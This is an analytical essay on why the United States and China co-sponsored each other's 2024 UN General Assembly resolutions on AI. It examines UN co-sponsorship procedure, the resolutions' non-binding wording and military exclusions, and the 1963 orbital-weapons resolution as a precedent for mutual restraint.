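# US and Chinese co-sponsorship of each other's 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions on AI

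## The two resolutions and how co-sponsorship works

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted its first two resolutions on artificial intelligence. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March (the March resolution), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July (the July resolution), on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and develop AI. Each government also added its name to the other's resolution as a co-sponsor. Both resolutions cover only civilian AI, and neither is binding on states.

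The exchange drew attention because the two governments were rivals in AI. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news that China had signed the American text, presented the signature as a rare diplomatic victory for the United States and a hint of further cooperation on AI safety. By contrast, when the Assembly adopted the Chinese text with American support three months later, Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called it the latest round in a "tug of war" between the two countries.

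Which reading is right matters because a government might hold back on some dangerous use of AI only if its rival did the same. It can't see the rival's intentions, so it has to judge from conduct, including public endorsements. Restraint is a state's choice to forgo or limit an AI capability, use or advantage that it could pursue. Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that binds it to nothing. A costly signal is an act that a state unwilling to show restraint would lose too much by imitating. The question is what an observer can learn from the 2024 exchange about either government's willingness to show restraint.

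Procedure partly determines how informative a country's co-sponsorship is. It is stronger evidence of the country's position if it was hard to give, or if the country could easily have withheld it.

### From draft to adoption

A General Assembly resolution on a subject like AI is a recommendation, so a state that ignores it breaks no law. Article 10, in *Chapter IV* of the UN Charter, allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and to "make recommendations" on it to states or to the Security Council. Articles 11 to 14 apply that power to particular fields, including peace and security and international cooperation, and bar the Assembly from making recommendations on disputes that the Security Council is handling, unless the Council asks. The March resolution creates no rules, starts no process towards a binding treaty and proposes no form of international AI governance,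 according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law.

According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, written for students who simulate the Assembly, a resolution usually starts with one state, the main sponsor, writing a draft. It may work with a few partners, and diplomats call the states that draft and present a text together the core group. The main sponsor then takes the draft to other delegations, which propose wording, and the sponsors decide what to accept. The draft lists all its sponsors alphabetically, without distinguishing partners who helped write it from states that merely signed in time.

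In the full Assembly, sponsors normally finish this bargaining before they formally submit, or table, the draft. UN staff then turn it into an official document, translate it into the organisation's six languages and circulate it, which takes at least three days. Members should have it by the day before they act on it, although they can waive that rule. A state that adds its name after tabling is therefore usually joining a finished text. It may well have shaped the wording in the earlier talks, but it is unlikely to change it after tabling.

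Co-sponsoring takes little effort. The main sponsor invites other states to join, and any state that wants to join fills in a form. States that sign before the draft is tabled are listed on it. Those that sign later are listed in an addendum, and a UN official reads out their names just before adoption, after which the list closes. According to UN guidelines for submitting drafts, in an edition that predates the two AI resolutions, delegations already in the hall can still join in the last few minutes by pressing a button at their seats.

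The United Nations guide equates co-sponsoring a draft with giving it "strong support". The Assembly sets no minimum number of co-sponsors, so a main sponsor that collects a hundred does so to display support or as insurance. Co-sponsors' names go into the meeting record but not the published resolution, so China isn't listed on the March resolution and the United States isn't listed on the July one.

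The General Assembly then decides whether to adopt the draft, usually without a vote. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the draft adopted. Diplomats also call this adoption by consensus, but it does not mean that every government supports the text. Some go along because they hold no strong view. Others have considerable objections and would find it hard to vote in favour, but are willing to stay quiet when the great majority wants the text. A single formal objection breaks the consensus, but the sponsors can then ask for a vote. On most subjects, a simple majority of those voting yes or no is enough, so one government usually cannot block a text by objecting.

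The March resolution was adopted without a vote, which strictly means that none of the 193 members objected enough to stop it. *The UN adopts a resolution* (Lederer, 2024), a same-day Associated Press report, took this to mean that all 193 supported the text, a common description that is too generous.

A state can also let a text pass and put its disagreement on the record by explaining its position in a statement. The strongest such statement "dissociates" the state from a passage or from the whole text. In 2025, according to the UN press service, an American delegate dissociated from an entire resolution, partly because it reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the UN's plan of development goals. Argentina's delegate dissociated only from the paragraph that mentioned the Agenda.

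In 2024, a government facing its rival's AI draft could demand a vote and lose, let the draft pass in silence, or let it pass and then state its objections. None of these required it to express support for the draft. Co-sponsoring goes further than any of them, and neither draft needed the rival's co-sponsorship to pass.

### The March resolution

American diplomats began negotiating towards the end of 2023. In an account in the Milwaukee Independent, a senior US official said the effort took about three months and involved hundreds of hours of direct talks with individual countries, 42 hours of negotiations and input from 120 nations. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, wrote of "nearly four months", probably because the two accounts count from different starting dates. All of these figures come from the American side, which had an incentive to present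 the result as hard-won, but they fit what others reported about the breadth of the talks.

Axios reported that developing countries got language added on AI's threat to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to the technology. An American official who briefed reporters anonymously described heated conversations with Russia and China, and said the drafters had generally accepted most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested. The drafters may therefore have removed much of what China disliked before it had to decide whether to co-sponsor the resolution.

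The United States tabled the draft resolution on 11 March. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists the United States and 54 other states as sponsors. They are mostly European states and American allies, with a number of African and Latin American countries, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, but not China. On 14 March the United States issued a joint statement with 53 other states and the European Union, which the EU's diplomatic service published as EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The signatories, which again did not include China, urged all remaining UN members to join the co-sponsors, who by then numbered more than 60.

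China was a co-sponsor a week later. The UN library's catalogue entry for the General Assembly draft lists China among the additional sponsors and cites the official record of the 21 March meeting, A/78/PV.63. The record doesn't show which day China signed, because it puts all the late sponsors in a single list without dates.

China was absent from the draft of 11 March, and Axios reported its signature before the Assembly's decision ten days later, so China joined between those dates. Its absence from the statement of 14 March suggests that it joined later in that period, although some co-sponsors didn't join the statement. Bloomberg wrote that China came in "at the last minute". That is a fair description of the signature but would be misleading about the diplomacy, because the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support since December, according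 to Axios.

The Assembly adopted the text on 21 March without a vote. Published totals of its sponsors differ by one. The tabled draft and the later additions list 123 different countries, including the United States; three of them (Djibouti, North Macedonia and Sierra Leone) appear twice. The South China Morning Post's *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution* agrees with that total, reporting that "China and 121 other nations" joined the United States. Lederer gave 123 in addition to the United States, or 124 in all.

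By the count from the lists, 70 member states allowed the March resolution to pass without signing it. They included Russia, Cuba and Iran, but also Mexico, a close partner of the United States, so not signing wasn't in itself a sign of hostility. If the anonymous official's account is right, Russia and Cuba had obtained many of the edits they wanted and still didn't sign. China, which had also obtained edits, did sign. Acceptable wording alone doesn't explain that decision, since it was only enough to keep other critics of the United States from objecting.

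### The July resolution

On 7 March 2024, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced that China would bring the Assembly a draft resolution on AI capacity-building. This was four days before the United States tabled its own draft and two weeks before the Assembly adopted it. When China co-sponsored the American text, it already knew that it would soon be asking other governments, including the United States, to co-sponsor its own. The timing is consistent with an exchange of favours, but also with a government that had decided to be constructive on both texts for other reasons.

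Negotiations ran through the spring. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported four rounds of consultations with member states in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). On 25 June, China tabled the resulting text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which opens with the names of 28 sponsors.

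The 28 initial sponsors were a very different group from those of the March resolution. They included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, but not Russia or any member of the European Union or the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. Fifteen of the 28 never co-sponsored the March resolution, and only four countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) sponsored both drafts when they were tabled. The two initial lists may roughly reflect which countries were diplomatically closer to each other, although the overlap grew considerably as more countries joined.

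The United States also co-sponsored late. It is not named in the draft of 25 June, but the record of the 1 July meeting, A/78/PV.97, lists it among the sponsors that joined after submission. It therefore joined within six days, a shorter interval than the one in which China had joined the American text. Again, the date of co-sponsorship gives little indication of when engagement began. After the adoption, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the whole process, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. His thanks suggest that the United States was involved before the final week, though they may have been a courtesy.

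By the time the Assembly acted, the Chinese text had over 140 sponsors, more than the American one. Xinhua's phrase "over 140 countries saying yes" is loose, because those countries were co-sponsors and nobody voted. The remaining members let the text pass, as they had the American one in March. This was ordinary, since the Assembly adopted four resolutions on 1 July, all without a vote, according to *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, a United Nations press summary of the meetings. The other three created a World Fair Play Day, a World Kiswahili Language Day and a World Conjoined Twins Day.

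Neither government seems to have told the Assembly why it was backing its rival's text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* summarises the American delegate's speech introducing the draft in March but mentions no Chinese statement on AI. The overview at the top of the UN's July press summary describes the Chinese text but names no speaker on it. These summaries are written for journalists and aren't official records, so they could have left out a short statement.

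The fullest explanation came from China's Fu, who told reporters outside the chamber on 1 July that the two resolutions were complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. He said China looked forward to intensifying its cooperation with the United States on AI. He also criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June, four days before China tabled its draft, to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu called the measures sanctions and wanted them lifted. ABC News reported his argument that they would divide the world over the standards and rules that govern AI, and that they did nothing to foster the inclusive business environment called for in the new resolution, which the United States had just co-sponsored.

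## What the two texts ask of states

Fu's complaint about American investment rules relied on one paragraph of the July resolution, which the United States had co-sponsored. Whether that paragraph supports the complaint depends on the exact wording, as does most of what the two governments endorsed.

A General Assembly resolution opens with a preamble, which gives background and reasons in clauses that begin with words like "recognizing" or "noting with concern". The Assembly then sets out what it wants done in numbered paragraphs, called operative paragraphs. Each one opens with a verb that shows how firmly the Assembly is asking. "Encourages" is mild and "calls upon" is somewhat firmer, while "requests" usually introduces a task for the UN's own staff. Neither AI resolution contains "decides", the verb the Assembly uses to set up a body or start a negotiation.

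### Aims, verbs and duties

In both resolutions, the General Assembly resolves to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", meaning the gaps in who can get and use the technology. The March text deals mainly with how governments and companies should build and use AI so that it serves the UN's development goals. Its longest paragraph lists 17 measures for governments to promote, such as testing systems before release and labelling AI-generated content. The July text deals mainly with help for developing countries through training courses, joint laboratories, finance and technology transfers.

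| | March resolution (78/265) | July resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Build developing countries' capacity to develop and use AI |
| Opening verbs of the operative paragraphs | "Resolves" 2, "calls upon" 2, "encourages" 3, others 6; no "requests" | "Resolves" 1, "calls upon" 6, "encourages" 5, "requests" 1, others 2 |
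| Main qualifiers | "where appropriate"; "on mutually agreed terms"; "within their respective mandates and resources" | "where appropriate"; "on mutually agreed terms"; "within existing resources" |
| Passage closest to restraint | Stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to rights | Consider benefits and risks when scaling up tools such as open-source AI |
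| Military AI | Outside the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems | Outside the whole resolution |
| Duties with a named actor and a date | None | None for states; one report by the Secretary-General |
| Follow-up | Looks forward to a UN digital compact and a 2025 review of earlier digital summits | The Secretary-General's report; looks forward to the same compact and to an expert body's final report |

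The July resolution uses the firmer verbs more often, but it asks less of states than those verbs suggest. Only one of its six "calls upon" paragraphs names member states. The others address UN bodies, other organisations or "the international community", for which no particular government is accountable.

Qualifiers weaken much of the rest. The Assembly encourages the 17 measures in the March resolution "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities and circumstances", so a government that adopted none of them could reply that none suited it. Both texts provide for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the March draft, she said the United States understood these words to mean "a voluntary basis", according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024). On that reading, a government or company that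 refuses to share a technology goes against neither resolution. No other government's reading of the text appears in that record. Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position, but the Assembly's president had already moved on to another item and refused her the floor.

Neither resolution specifies a sum of money or a deadline for states. The July text "encourages" states to do more, in particular developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so". China calls itself a developing country, so it arguably put itself among the donors. The wording is softer than Fortune (2024) suggested when it carried an Associated Press report describing the text as urging wealthy nations to close the gap with poorer ones. Nine civil society groups criticised the March text on similar grounds in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights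 and sustainable development*, which called further commitments, including on funding, urgent.

Neither resolution requires states to report anything. The only task with a named actor and a date is in the last paragraph of the July text, where the Assembly requests the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face in AI capacity-building. The report is due at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. The Secretary-General has to produce it "within existing resources, processes and documents", which rules out new money and perhaps even a separate document.

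*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, a legal assessment in the American Journal of International Law, describes the March text as setting goals and principles, not rules or a path to a treaty. This is closer to the resolution's wording than Mishra's article for the UN's news service, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, which overstates the text by calling it the Assembly's first resolution "on regulating the emerging field".

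The same note describes obligations adopted elsewhere at the time. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, adopted a convention that requires its parties to take measures on AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the American government. The resolution takes the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from that order, but it only encourages "effective measures" for evaluation and testing and does not include the duty to share test results.

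### The call to stop using some systems

Paragraph 5 of the March resolution comes closest to restricting AI use. In it, the Assembly calls upon all member states to "refrain from or cease the use of artificial intelligence systems" that cannot comply with international human rights law or that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of ...". The paragraph has none of the "where appropriate" language that softens the 17 measures. The groups behind the ARTICLE 19 statement strongly commended the paragraph and noted that getting such messages across had been "an uphill battle".

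Even so, it is hard to identify a system that either government would have had to stop using. A system fails the first test only if it has no lawful use. Police might use face recognition to find a missing child, so face recognition as such would probably pass. A system could fail the "undue risks" test more easily, but the Assembly didn't define the phrase or name anyone to apply it.

Each government therefore judges its own systems, and the two have different treaty obligations. In 2024 the United States had ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights, while China had ratified only the second. The call also covers only use, so a state could develop such a system or sell it abroad without going against that wording. However, the same paragraph begins with a general demand for respect for human rights throughout a system's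 life cycle.

The Assembly named no specific technologies. The civil society groups wanted states to go further and ban emotion recognition and gender detection, which in their view infringe human rights by design. The European Union's AI Act, which EU governments approved in May 2024, bans specific uses such as social scoring and predictive policing. A critic of China could argue that its mass surveillance in Xinjiang fails the March resolution's test, and a critic of the United States could say the same of American predictive policing. Either government could answer that its systems comply, and the resolution provides no way to settle the dispute.

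The principle wasn't new in March 2024 either. In July 2023, Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital rights group that later signed the joint statement, regretted that another UN resolution lacked a recommendation to halt or ban AI incompatible with human rights law. That December, the UN General Assembly recognised in *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* that certain applications of new digital technologies "are not compatible" with that law. Both AI resolutions cite the December text. Because the Assembly had already endorsed the principle, endorsing it again in March was a smaller concession.

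The July resolution does not repeat the call in paragraph 5 of the March resolution. Its preamble reaffirms the March resolution, along with three other Assembly texts, so China's draft indirectly endorsed that paragraph. The July text also uses the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and repeats the March list of stages in a system's life, from pre-design to decommissioning.

China's July resolution covers privacy and risk in less detail than the US resolution adopted in March. The March text includes "privacy preserving" among the qualities of a trustworthy system. The July text has its own list of these qualities but does not contain the word "privacy" anywhere. According to the March preamble, misused AI systems "pose risks", and a list of harms follows, including discrimination, accidents and threats from malicious actors. According to the July preamble, such systems "could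 pose potential risks and challenges", but no list follows.

Several other passages call for care but would not limit which AI systems a government could build. Under the March resolution, governments would promote human oversight of automated decisions, ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and the sharing of information about risks. The passage on sharing information contains the only reference in either resolution to "advanced artificial intelligence systems". In July the Assembly encouraged states to consider both benefits and risks when scaling up open-source AI, whose components others can use and modify.

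### Limits that neither text contains

Neither resolution limits how developers train AI systems, how much computing power they use or how fast they proceed. Where the Assembly mentions these subjects, it usually wants more. Both texts mention training in connection with bias and the range of languages in training data. The only mention of computing power is in the March text, in a passage on helping developing countries "harness data and compute resources". In both texts, the Assembly is concerned that developing countries can't keep up with the pace of AI, and the July text includes "accelerating innovation" among its aims. In March the Assembly also stressed that standards for trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation".

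The South Centre (2024), a Geneva-based think tank run by developing countries, noted this positive framing. It judged that the March text recognised some of the risks, "though not sufficiently".

Neither text asks states to limit weapons, because both exclude military AI. The March preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as those "in the non-military domain". The July preamble states more directly that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes".

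The March resolution excludes military systems in its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but paragraph 5 refers simply to "artificial intelligence systems". Read literally, its call to stop using some systems could apply to military ones. The American Journal of International Law note treats the whole resolution as non-military. Under either reading, the resolution covers police and border surveillance unless a government chooses to call them military.

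ARTICLE 19 and the other groups objected to the exclusion. They argued that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law, and that words like "safe" and "trustworthy" should apply to military AI at least as much as to civilian AI. They also pointed out that no standard exists for separating civilian from military AI when a system is dual-use. This last objection matters most for a rivalry over general-purpose AI, because the same model can write software for a bank or an army, and a government can claim that whatever it declines to limit is military.

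Excluding military AI removed many of the issues on which the two governments would have found it hardest to make concessions to each other. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly she hoped the talks would be a model for later ones on military AI. The United States was already addressing that subject through a separate, non-binding declaration.

### Two disputed passages in the July text

In the sixth paragraph, which Fu used against the American investment rules, the Assembly calls on the international community to create a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. Chinese state media gave this call prominence. The China Daily report *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (Zhang, 2024) presented such an environment in its opening sentence as one of the resolution's two aims, alongside capacity-building.

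The American resolution, adopted in March, already contained almost the same words. In its ninth paragraph, the Assembly recognised the need for more collaboration to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China may have proposed the words, since American officials said they had accepted many Chinese edits, but no public evidence shows who did. The July resolution gave the phrase its own paragraph and a firmer verb. The United States endorsed this stronger version, which was harder for it to refuse because it had already sponsored the weaker one.

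Each government could accept the paragraph because the Assembly didn't define "non-discriminatory". On the Chinese reading, rules that cut Chinese companies off from American chips or capital clearly discriminate. The United States could answer that the paragraph covers only safe, secure and trustworthy systems in the civilian domain, while it has defended its chip controls largely by pointing to military uses. It could also argue that China's barriers to foreign companies are discriminatory. Elsewhere in the July text, the Assembly refers to "fair competition" and "respecting intellectual property rights", two subjects on which American governments have long criticised China.

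In the other passage, which is in the preamble, the Assembly notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter "could hinder the development and innovation of artificial intelligence and global cooperation". It gives no example of such an action, but China's proposals in a parallel negotiation suggest that China had sanctions in mind. That spring, governments were also discussing the Global Digital Compact, a broader UN agreement on digital cooperation. Devex, a news outlet that covers international development, reported that China wanted the compact to urge states to "refrain from abusing unilateral coercive measures" that damage other countries' digital economies. At the UN, critics usually use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised.

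That term doesn't appear in the July resolution, but China could still read the preamble as a criticism of American sanctions and export controls. The United States, which doesn't accept that these measures violate the Charter, could read it as a warning about other countries' conduct. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the American mission to the UN, said negotiators had shaped the Chinese resolution to advance the American approach from March.

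### The missing drafts

Earlier drafts would show what each government gave up, but none from the 2024 negotiations appears to be public. The drafts that the sponsors tabled are public, but they don't show these concessions because the bargaining was over by then. The Assembly adopted the American draft of 11 March unchanged. The Chinese draft of 25 June, which Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces, has the same wording as the resolution of 1 July.

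Successive drafts were published while states negotiated a UN scientific panel on AI in 2025. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows, for example, that an explicit exclusion of military AI entered that text only in the third revision, in June 2025. Nobody can date the military exclusions in the 2024 resolutions this way.

Axios obtained the first American draft in December 2023 and described it but did not reproduce it. According to its report, the draft condemned any misuse of AI that undermines peace and human rights, while the adopted text contains no condemnation. Under the draft, governments would also support "human decision-making alternatives" for people whom an AI system harms. The adopted text keeps this idea, but only "where appropriate and relevant" and as one option among several.

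But press descriptions are an imperfect guide to wording. Axios later reported that developing countries had secured language on electricity and broadband, but the adopted text contains neither word, only more general passages on digital infrastructure and connectivity. The March text probably became milder between December and its adoption, but the public evidence doesn't show whether China, Russia, Cuba or another government asked for that. There is no description of an earlier draft of the July text to compare it with.

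## The case that the endorsements showed willingness to cooperate

American officials welcomed the March resolution as a global agreement. Thomas-Greenfield said all 193 members had "spoken in one voice" and had chosen to govern AI instead of letting it govern them. The Philippine news site Interaksyon (2024) reported her remarks in *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution*. Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the world now had "a baseline set of principles" for AI. In *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, Harris (2024) wrote that "all nations must be guided by a common set of understandings". She wanted governments to address every kind of risk, from bias against individuals to catastrophes that threaten humanity.

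The statements by Sullivan and Harris show that the United States wanted common principles. Neither mentioned China, so the statements do not show what the United States thought of China's co-sponsorship. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also presented the July resolution as collective work, saying that China had "widely accommodated legitimate opinions and suggestions".

The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its part in the July text and told reporters that China was "ready to work with the US on the issue of AI", according to China Daily. In *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Fu also said the two countries' leaders had discussed AI. Lederer concluded that the two governments "have been cooperating on these first important international steps". Axios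 had already read China's signature in March as a hint of more cooperation to come.

Willingness to cooperate could mean that the two governments were willing to work together on AI at all, or that each would accept limits on its own AI if the other did. The arguments that the endorsements showed such willingness support the first, more modest claim much better than the second.

### Lending prestige to a rival

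Each government could have let its rival's resolution pass without co-sponsoring it, as 70 members did with the American text in March. By co-sponsoring, it helped the rival look like a leader. Forty of the co-sponsors stood with Thomas-Greenfield when she presented the joint statement of 14 March to reporters, according to the United Nations' *Linda Thomas-Greenfield (USA) on the resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The states behind that statement were largely American allies and partners. After China co-sponsored the American text, critics could no longer dismiss it as the work of one camp, and American co-sponsorship did the same for China's text in July.

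The March resolution didn't need China's support to pass, though Axios thought that support guaranteed a large margin. China's co-sponsorship gave the United States almost entirely prestige, even though the two governments were competing for influence over the rules. China may have agreed earlier to co-sponsor in return for changes to the text, but such a trade would also be a form of cooperation.

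The co-sponsorships are decent evidence against the view that each government opposes whatever the other proposes. They are much weaker evidence that either government would restrain itself in competing over the technology. The United States co-sponsored China's July text within ten days of proposing new limits on investment in Chinese AI, so it evidently didn't expect co-sponsorship to constrain that policy.

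### The contacts before and between the resolutions

The endorsements look more significant alongside other contacts from the same period. In early November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The summit led to an international scientific report and further summits. However, the signatories set no limits on any model, and China did not join a separate plan for governments to test new models before release.

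Two weeks later, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at Woodside in California. According to the American summary, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. This promise of talks was the meeting's only result on AI. The following month, Thomas-Greenfield began seeking China's support for the March resolution. One would expect this timing if the leaders had just told their officials that they could work together on AI, though it may be a coincidence.

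US and Chinese officials held the promised talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, between the adoption of the two resolutions. They discussed AI risks and how each country governed the technology. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no measures.

The sequence of events makes it harder to treat the co-sponsorships as isolated gestures. The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution less than seven weeks after the unproductive Geneva meeting, so that meeting didn't end the cooperation. A supporter of this reading could also point to Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

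The Geneva meeting counts somewhat against the ambitious claim. Of all these contacts, it gave the two governments the best chance to discuss limits privately, without satisfying more than a hundred other states, and they announced nothing. First meetings often produce little, so this isn't strong evidence of unwillingness. But the visible agreements of this period came from the meetings and texts that required the least of either government.

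On 1 July, Fu came somewhat closer to the subject of limits. According to Lederer, he said that governments needed to take measures to reduce the dangers of AI, and that China broadly supported an idea then under discussion for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. He did not name any measure that China itself would take.

### Small steps that invite a reply

The American psychologist Charles Osgood offered a theory of how such modest acts could matter. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed a way for hostile states to reduce tension without first negotiating a treaty. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One state announces that it wants to reduce tension, takes a small conciliatory step and invites its rival to respond. It keeps its ability to retaliate, so it loses little if the rival exploits the gesture.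 If the rival responds in kind, the first state can risk a larger step.

Osgood thought of this as an arms race in reverse. In an arms race, too, each side responds to the other's steps without negotiating. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the strategy, opens with a passage describing the arms race as "the result of unilateral initiatives by each side".

The 2024 exchange broadly fits the pattern Osgood described. China co-sponsored the American resolution in March, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one in July. The exchange still fits despite new American investment rules, because Osgood expected states to keep protecting themselves while making small concessions.

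The endorsements fit Osgood's proposal less well in two ways. He wanted the first state to say publicly what it was doing and why, so that its rival wouldn't mistake the step for a trick or an accident, but neither government explained its signature to the Assembly. He also wanted the steps to grow, and the American signature in July was the same kind of act as the Chinese one in March. If the two governments had arranged a swap in advance, the July signature shows only that the United States kept a small bargain, which would be a weak basis for trust.

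### How a 1963 resolution became a treaty

Supporters of the cooperative reading can answer that a non-binding text may still lead to a binding one. In resolution 1884 of October 1963, for example, the General Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and just over three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty requiring this.

Both the United States and the Soviet Union had looked into orbital nuclear weapons. According to Buono's *The Cosmic Bomb* (2025), a chapter in a history of American space diplomacy, the US Air Force studied satellites that could drop nuclear bombs. In 1961 the Soviet Union began work on a missile that would travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit before striking. Each government had also rejected a demand from the other. The United States wanted to inspect spacecraft, and the Soviet Union wanted the Americans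 to give up their foreign bases.

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that the test damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. President Kennedy's advisers still unanimously opposed a ban without inspections. Kennedy asked them to reconsider whether the United States could rely on its own means of detection, and suggested that even a declaration "might be in our interest", as Buono recounts.

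The first public step came on 5 September 1962, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit and would not start one. He warned that it would respond if the Soviet Union put such weapons into orbit. On 17 October American officials privately proposed a ban, and the Soviet side again asked for the bases to be removed.

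The General Assembly adopted resolution 1884 exactly a year after that refusal. During that year, the two governments had come close to nuclear war over Cuba and had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Soviet Union, by then making good use of its own spy satellites, had stopped objecting to American ones. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the US State Department that his government had been wary of inspections. According to Porteous, Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on them. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Assembly on 19 September that his country was ready for a ban. Kennedy restated the American intention the next day.

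American officials argued over the wording because they expected it to matter. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting of 8 October records a proposal to say "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons". Some officials, apparently in the Defense Department, hoped this would allow nuclear weapons in orbit that could destroy satellites. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, replied that everyone would read the phrase as including all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States meant anything else it had better stay out. The final text names both. Kennedy preferred a resolution to a formal agreement because it "would avoid Congressional problems", so it appealed partly because it was easy to adopt.

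The UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) welcomed the US and Soviet governments' stated intentions not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. It then "solemnly" called upon all states to refrain from placing such weapons in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, as it later did with both AI resolutions.

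The resolution proved useful two years later, in 1965, when the Soviet Union paraded what it called "orbital" rockets through Moscow. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), a declassified American briefing paper, the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson then met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, three times. Thompson accepted that the parade broke no express term of the resolution but asked the Soviet Union to reaffirm its support. Dobrynin pointed out that his country had sponsored the text, and that it did not ban the development of such rockets. He then assured Thompson that the Soviet Union would keep complying as long as other states did. When he accused the United States of planning a space laboratory to practise bombing from orbit, Thompson gave an assurance in return.

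Both governments submitted draft treaties in June 1966. They signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, and it came into force that October. Article IV contains almost the same ban as the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* describes resolution 1884 and another 1963 resolution, on legal principles for space, as the basis of the treaty.

### How far the precedent fits 2024

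The most important difference is how specific the texts were. In 1963 the two governments named an act they would forgo, and everyone knew roughly what would break the promise. Thompson could therefore ask Dobrynin a definite question and get a definite answer. The nearest equivalent in 2024 is the March resolution's call to "refrain from or cease" using certain AI systems. The verb is the same as in 1963, but the Assembly left each government to decide which systems the call covered. Fu's complaint about American investment rules shows the result, because it relied on words that each government could interpret differently.

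The governments' interests differed too. By 1963 neither superpower badly wanted bombs in orbit. They looked expensive and less effective than the missiles both already had, and US officials feared that each new space weapon would provoke another to counter it. The Soviet Union had also come to tolerate US spy satellites, a gain the United States valued. Buono's *A Celestial Magna Carta* (2025) reports a common criticism of the later treaty, that the governments had forbidden things neither wanted to do. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space.

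That criticism goes a little too far. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought orbital weapons might soon compete with land- and sea-based missiles, so the United States gave up an option that some of its commanders wanted to keep. A government with little desire for a weapon may still build one if it fears that its rival will, and the statements of 1962 and 1963 reduced that fear. Each government also made its restraint conditional on the other's, so the episode shows how mutual restraint can begin.

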